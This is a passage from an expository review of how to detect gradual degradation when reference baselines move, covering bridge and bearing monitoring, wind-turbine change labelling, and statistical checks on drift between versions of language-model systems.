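Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop, and z_α and z_β depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed drops. With an initial accuracy of 80 percent, a window of 20 turns, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent detection rate, the smallest drop that a single test can detect in one conversation is about 24 points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers this minimum to 5 points.

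Real detectors test many times and perform worse. In Şenol's simulations, reliable detection within 33 turns required accuracy to drop by about 50 points with one conversation, 20 points with six, and 10 points with 18. Pooling conversations doesn't make coherence or stability informative, so an operator would still need to know the correct answers for some of the turns.

The models in the study were not the strongest available, and the questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. Stronger models may keep track of such tasks for much longer. Şenol also did not test every possible signal. One untested option is to ask the model the same question without the earlier conversation and compare the answers, which would give the monitor a reference unaffected by the model's earlier mistakes.

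## Case studies of using information from outside the data stream

Instead of adapting as time passes, a detector can adapt only to causes that somebody has measured or declared. In an invented example, a bearing runs six degrees hotter than it did two years ago, when mechanics last found it sound. An engineer had fitted this formula to the year of readings before that inspection:

expected temperature = 30 + 0.2 × load + 0.5 × air temperature

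The average load has since risen from 60 to 65 percent of the maximum, which explains one degree of the six-degree rise. The air is two degrees warmer, which explains one more. The remaining four degrees exceed the detector's alarm threshold of 1.5 degrees, so it flags them. A baseline updated each month from the readings would have incorporated all six degrees, a quarter of a degree at a time.

The original bearing detector re-learned its version of this relation every month. Here the relation stays fixed and only the measured inputs change.

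### Bridges that change with the weather

Engineers have long used information from outside the data stream when monitoring bridges. Every structure vibrates at certain *natural frequencies*, which depend on its mass and stiffness. A crack reduces stiffness and lowers some of these frequencies, but the weather changes them too. *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) shows an undamaged bridge that vibrated in a different shape at 10 a.m. than at 5:30 p.m. the same day, because the sun heats one side in the morning and the other side later.

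Weather can change a bridge's natural frequencies more than damage does. Engineers monitored the Z24 highway bridge in Switzerland for a year before its demolition and deliberately damaged it near the end of that year. The air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect on the natural frequencies at about 30 percent for temperature and about 7 percent for the damage. An alarm limit wide enough to allow for the full temperature effect would miss the damage.

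The usual answer is to measure the weather and monitor what it doesn't explain:

residual = measured frequency − frequency expected at this temperature and humidity

*Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) applies covariate adjustment to KW51, a steel railway bridge in Belgium with hourly records of temperature and humidity. It models each day's readings as a curve instead of treating them separately. One version uses only temperature, another adds humidity, and a third uses no weather data and infers the weather's effect from the bridge's natural frequencies.

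Correcting only the average for environmental conditions may not be enough. According to *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), the correlations between KW51's frequencies also change with temperature and humidity, so a pair of readings that would be unusual on a mild day may be normal in a frost. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) therefore lets both the average and the spread depend on the measured conditions, which could reduce false alarms and reveal more damage.

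Such a model needs readings from the healthy structure in every kind of weather. Monitoring of the KW51 bridge began in October 2018, and a retrofit that changed the bridge's condition started in mid-May 2019. The readings from before the retrofit therefore include no June, July or August, and a model fitted to them would have to extrapolate how the bridge behaved in midsummer before the retrofit.

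### When damage and season move together

Measuring air temperature doesn't help detect damage if the two rise in step during the period used to fit the model. Suppose an engineer fits the bearing formula to readings from January to July, with the load constant. The air warms by 20 degrees, which should heat the bearing by 10. Wear adds 2 degrees over the same months, so the bearing warms by 12. The fitted effect of air temperature is then 12 / 20 = 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the residual in July is zero even though the bearing has worn.

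By the following January, the air is as cold as it was at the start, but the wear remains and has added 4 degrees in all. The formula predicts the original January temperature, so the residual is 4 degrees and the detector raises an alarm.

Correcting a bearing's temperature for air temperature reveals wear only if nobody refits the correction formula. From July to January, the bearing cools by 8 degrees while the air cools by 20. If the engineer refits the formula to those six months, the fitted effect becomes 0.4 degrees per degree of air temperature, and the January residual is zero again. Each refit on a short window hides the wear, even though the engineer has measured the air temperature perfectly.

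Separating the effects of wear from those of another cause is even harder when that cause changes in only one direction. If a turbine's load rises every year while its bearing wears, an engineer cannot tell from those years' readings alone how much each affects the temperature. The engineer could fit the formula relating load to temperature while mechanics know the bearing is sound, or lower the load for a day and see how far the temperature falls.

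The Z24 and KW51 bridges offer little evidence on this problem. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) dates the start of the Z24 damage to observation 3476, late in the record, while the strongest effects of cold appear between observations 1200 and 1500. KW51 changed during a single retrofit. Both data sets are good tests of whether a method can detect a fairly quick change in varying weather, but neither contains years of damage that grew alongside a changing climate or load.

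### Other ways to cope with temperature

Rezazadeh, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic critical review of structural health monitoring under environmental and operational variability*, reviewed 84 studies of methods for distinguishing damage from the effects of changing conditions. In one example, a device at the centre of a carbon-fibre plate sends out a short ultrasonic pulse, and sensors record when and how strongly it arrives. The pulse arrives later and weaker at 60 °C than at 0 °C, even though the plate is undamaged.

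Engineers can correct each new signal for temperature before comparing it with a stored one. Rezazadeh and colleagues describe a study of pipes in which this halved the false residuals under moderate temperature swings. Engineers can also store baselines for several temperatures, or calculate the missing ones. One method for carbon-fibre structures constructs the full set from only one or two measured baselines. These baselines depend on temperature rather than on the date, so they can stay fixed while the structure ages.

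Updating the reference removes that protection. *Adaptive reference updating for vibration-based structural health monitoring under varying environmental conditions* (2015) reports that an adaptive reference detected damage better than a fixed one in a numerical study. But by the s/α arithmetic, the adaptive reference would also absorb a slow enough decline. A method in the review that removes long-term drift from bridge strain readings carries the same risk, because slow damage can look like drift.

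About three quarters of the studies don't compare against a stored healthy state. In some of these *reference-free* methods, an engineer sends a pulse through a plate, reverses the received signal in time and sends it back. In an undamaged plate this should approximately recreate the original pulse, and at certain frequencies the result hardly depends on temperature. This expected result comes from the physics of how waves travel, so it doesn't change as the plate ages, but the method can detect only damage that disturbs the reconstruction.

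Other reference-free methods compare similar parts or machines at the same moment. Turbines on one wind farm share the weather, so a turbine that behaves differently from the others should be inspected. This approach is also useful for aircraft because, as Farrar and colleagues point out, nobody will damage copies of an aircraft in many ways just to train a detector. They cite a study that transferred a damage classifier between the wings of two aircraft models, but warn that transfer can worsen results when the structures are too different.

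| Approach | What it compares a reading with | How slow damage could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling known causes | A fixed relation to measured conditions | Damage grew with the weather during fitting |
| Updating the reference | Recent readings | The reference absorbs it |
| Several baselines | Healthy readings at the same temperature | Someone adds readings from a damaged structure |
| Comparing similar machines | Other machines at the same time | All of them wear alike |

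Rezazadeh and colleagues rate reference-free methods as the most adaptable. Their scores summarise published experience rather than results from a common test, so they don't show which approach would detect a ten-year decline first.

### Labelling changes on wind turbines

People often have to identify the cause of a change in wind turbine data. Martinez and colleagues built a web page that shows experts a turbine's power residual, the difference between its actual power and the power expected from wind speed, turbulence and air temperature. Experts mark any period in which the residual has shifted, grade the severity of the shift, and choose a possible cause, such as a miscalibrated sensor, a maintenance action or a limit on power. They also state how confident they are in the label.

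Once the cause is labelled, the operator can decide whether to update the model or, as with wear, leave it unchanged. But the experts' chart has to come from a model that hasn't learned the fault. Martinez and colleagues train several models on separate batches of data and combine them, so that a fault in one batch has little influence. They also discard inputs unlike anything in the training data, and recommend training on a full year of data to cover every season. Slow wear is harder to exclude this way than a brief fault, because it affects many batches to some degree.

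Four experts labelled events from 98 turbines over three years. Martinez and colleagues then ran ten standard change detectors and compared their alarms with the labels:

| Detector | Share of labelled periods it found | Share of its alarms that matched a label |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 82% | 41% |
| STEPD | 82% | 26% |
| SeqDrift2 | 74% | 52% |
| GMA | 32% | 57% |

By the experts' standard, more than four in ten alarms from even the most precise detector were false. If each alarm triggered retraining, many turbines would get new models unnecessarily. The detectors' task was also easier than the operator's, because it only involved detecting a change, not deciding whether the change was wear. The study therefore doesn't test a system that distinguishes wear from legitimate change, though it does provide a way to collect labelled cases.

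The labels are uncertain because the experts judged the charts by eye. Martinez and colleagues planned to add maintenance work orders later. A dated order for a new sensor would be much stronger evidence than the shape of a curve.

Operators can also use measured causes of change to decide when to retrain a model. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) propose that a machine monitor suspend its anomaly decisions when it detects a new operating regime, retrain, and then resume. A plant that records changes in process settings can schedule retraining from those records instead. Using the records is safer when a machine declines slowly, because wear doesn't change the recorded settings and so doesn't trigger retraining.

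### Declaring what an update may change

A developer can always record its own updates as causes of change. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose that a developer state in advance which inputs an update should affect, a region they call a *declared change envelope*. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration before training, so nobody can change the region afterwards to fit the result.

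The developer then gives the old and new models the same questions. If E is the declared region, the *leakage* is

λ = probability that the two models' answers differ, given that the question is outside E

The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only measures whether the models agree. With a sequential bound, like those used to monitor risk, the developer can stop checking as soon as there is enough evidence. If none of the answers to t questions outside the region change, leakage is at most about log((t + 1)/0.05) / t with 95 percent confidence. About 450 such questions are enough to show that leakage is below 2 percent.

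In tests on multiple-choice questions, ordinary updates changed many answers outside the subject being trained. Usama and Qadir trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. The training changed 22.1 percent of its answers to medical questions and 9.9 percent of its answers to everything else. Regrouping the questions into different batches, by comparison, changed only 0.7 percent. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so a standard test would not have revealed a problem, but 7.7 percent of the answers there had switched between right and wrong.

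A change to the training reduced the leakage:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average divergence from the current model's answers

The second term uses unlabelled questions in the same format as those the model will receive. Leakage from the medical update fell to 3.3 percent with β = 1 and to 1.4 percent with β = 10, but the update lost part of its small medical gain on this model. An update that changed how the model classified news stories kept its full effect while its leakage fell from 21.8 to 1.6 percent.

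The anchor in this formula is the model currently in use, so over a series of updates it is itself a moving baseline. Usama and Qadir therefore also compared the result of four successive updates with the frozen original:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the original after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift from the original after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit from adding up the anchored steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
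| Upper limit from comparing directly with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

These figures count only changes outside all four declared regions. The limits show why it is useful to keep the original model. Adding up the changes from each update counts an answer twice if it changes and then changes back, and it also adds up the statistical margins. With 5 percent allowed per update, the total would reach 100 percent after 20 updates and no longer rule anything out. Comparing the current model directly with the original stays informative after any number of updates, and it would reveal an accumulation of small changes like that seen in bio-creep.

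Low average leakage can hide a concentrated change. One anchored update, meant to alter a set of facts, changed only 5.3 percent of Qwen's other answers overall but about 90 percent of its answers about neighbouring facts. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying important groups of questions separately.

The method does not yet work for conversation. Regrouping the prompts changed the substance of 21 percent of Qwen's chat responses and 11 percent of Llama's without any update, so no update could stay within a limit of a few percent. For an assistant that trains on everything its users do, the declared region would also have to include almost everything, and if it covered all inputs, leakage outside it would be zero by definition.

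Regulators already accept changes that developers declare in advance. Usama and Qadir note that the EU AI Act exempts learning-driven changes from a new assessment if the initial one covered them, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers specify future modifications beforehand. Leakage tests could help show that an update stayed within such a plan, but not that the planned changes were good or that the environment being modelled had not got worse.

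### A statistic for changes in behaviour

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler check for deployed language-model systems. For each request in a fixed test set, the developer records whether the system answers, abstains, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. The drift between version t and the next is

D(t, t+1) = probability that the two versions choose different outcomes

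When an outcome changes, someone can inspect that request, though the change isn't necessarily a fault. Abbas and colleagues pair the fixed set with a fresh one so that the test also covers new kinds of request. They present no experiments and acknowledge that the statistic misses cases where the system still answers but gives a worse answer.

Comparing consecutive versions can also miss gradual change, as any moving baseline can. Suppose an assistant passes 100 of 1,000 test requests to a person, and each of twelve updates makes it answer five more of them itself. D is 0.005 for each update, and a reviewer who sees five plausible changes each time may approve them all. After the twelfth update, the assistant passes on only 40 requests, and D measured from the original version is 0.06. The developer can make this second comparison with the same formula if it has kept the first version's results.

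### Asking a language model what went wrong

Outside information is often in the form of text, such as a maintenance log or a description of what each measurement means. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, used a language model to bring such knowledge to failing prediction models. Their system, H-LLM, works in four steps:

1. A statistical detector notices that the data or the model's errors have changed.
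2. The language model receives summaries of the old and new data and suggests possible causes, with evidence. In one case it pointed out that insulin levels can't be negative.
3. It proposes remedies for the likely causes, such as removing impossible values before retraining.
4. The system tries the remedies on recent data and adopts the one with the lowest error.

Rauba and colleagues simulated a diabetes model, abruptly changed the relation between patients' details and the disease, and corrupted some of the data. With 5 percent of the values in three columns corrupted, the old model was 44 percent accurate. Retraining on all the new data raised accuracy to 69 percent, while their method, H-LLM, reached 90 percent. At 20 percent corruption, H-LLM's lead over retraining shrank to 9 points, with 70 percent accuracy against 61. On five real data sets with artificially corrupted inputs, H-LLM's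 gain over retraining ranged from 2 points for airline data to more than 20 for poker hands.

The results support diagnosis before adaptation, but mostly for faults that are sudden and easy to see. H-LLM starts only after a detector has flagged a change, and it identified the corrupted variable better when the corruption was more obvious. It is therefore poorly suited to a bearing that warms by half a degree a month, because the detector may miss the change and the faulty variable would be harder to identify.

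A deeper problem is that the last step rewards whatever makes predictions accurate again. The language model could correctly diagnose wear, and the system would still learn the worn state as normal. A version for machinery would need to include remedies such as leaving the model unchanged and sending a mechanic, and to score them by something other than prediction error.

Later work has used statistics for diagnosis, but Oda's method has the same difficulty with wear. Leest and colleagues propose that a data pipeline record its own failed matches, which is more useful here because it adds evidence about the cause. A language model could combine records like these. If a temperature jumped by two degrees and the log showed no new sensor, the model could at least flag the change as unexplained.

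### Stale references and missing records

The most practical objection to a fixed reference is that it goes out of date. The old baseline for the Tamar Suspension Bridge in England became invalid as soon as engineers added cables and replaced the deck (Rezazadeh et al.).

The best approach is to renew the reference on a stated date, for a stated reason, and keep the old one. For example, a technician who replaces a bearing's temperature sensor could run both sensors for a week, find that the new one reads 2.0 degrees higher, and log "+2.0, new sensor, 1 March". The difference between today's reference and the first one is the sum of such entries, and any entry without a known cause stands out. If the unexplained entries add up to more than the alarm limit, the operator inspects the bearing, even if each entry was small.

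A repair is harder to handle, because nobody can measure the old and new structures side by side. Farrar and colleagues observe that a repaired structure has a new normal condition, so engineers have to collect a new reference. That reference will include any fault the repair left behind. Inspecting the structure when the reference is renewed reduces this risk, so engineers need more than the date of the repair.

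Weather records can also be incomplete. On KW51, 57 daily temperature curves and 66 humidity curves were missing 4 to 100 percent of their values, and *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) notes longer gaps in some other weather variables. Without these records, a model can still estimate the weather's effect from the way several frequencies usually move together, but damage that moved them in the same pattern would then look like weather.

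It is safer to keep a change out of the baseline until somebody has explained it. The four remaining degrees in the bearing example could come from wear, dust on the cooling fins or an unrecorded change of grease, so they justify an inspection. Finding the reasons takes labour. On the ships that Tveten and Stakkeland monitored, it would have meant investigating every change to the cooling that the monitoring system had no data on. An operator with thousands of machines might investigate only the largest residuals, but would have to keep the smaller ones on record so that it could still detect a gradual build-up.

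### When the people who approve changes adapt too

A log of approved changes is only as reliable as the judgment of the people who approve them. Their standards can shift, as those of Chatbot Arena's voters did, and Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions. A reviewer who has accepted many explanations that the weather was probably the cause may accept the next one without checking it.

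Several precautions make this less likely. A team can write down what counts as deterioration before it sees the new data, as developers do with a declared envelope. More than one person can judge the same case independently, which Martinez and colleagues planned for because experts' criteria differ. A manager could also mix undated charts from earlier years into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers now approve a chart they once rejected, given the same information, their standard has probably slipped.

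Abbas and colleagues argue that an operator shouldn't set the limits on acceptable harm alone, because it benefits from loose ones. They suggest that regulators, independent auditors or the people who bear the risk help set the limits, and that operators publish them with the reasons behind them. Published limits can still loosen over time, because each new declaration could be slightly broader than the last. The fingerprint on a declared envelope shows only that nobody altered that declaration after training, so an auditor would also need to compare the newest declaration with the first.
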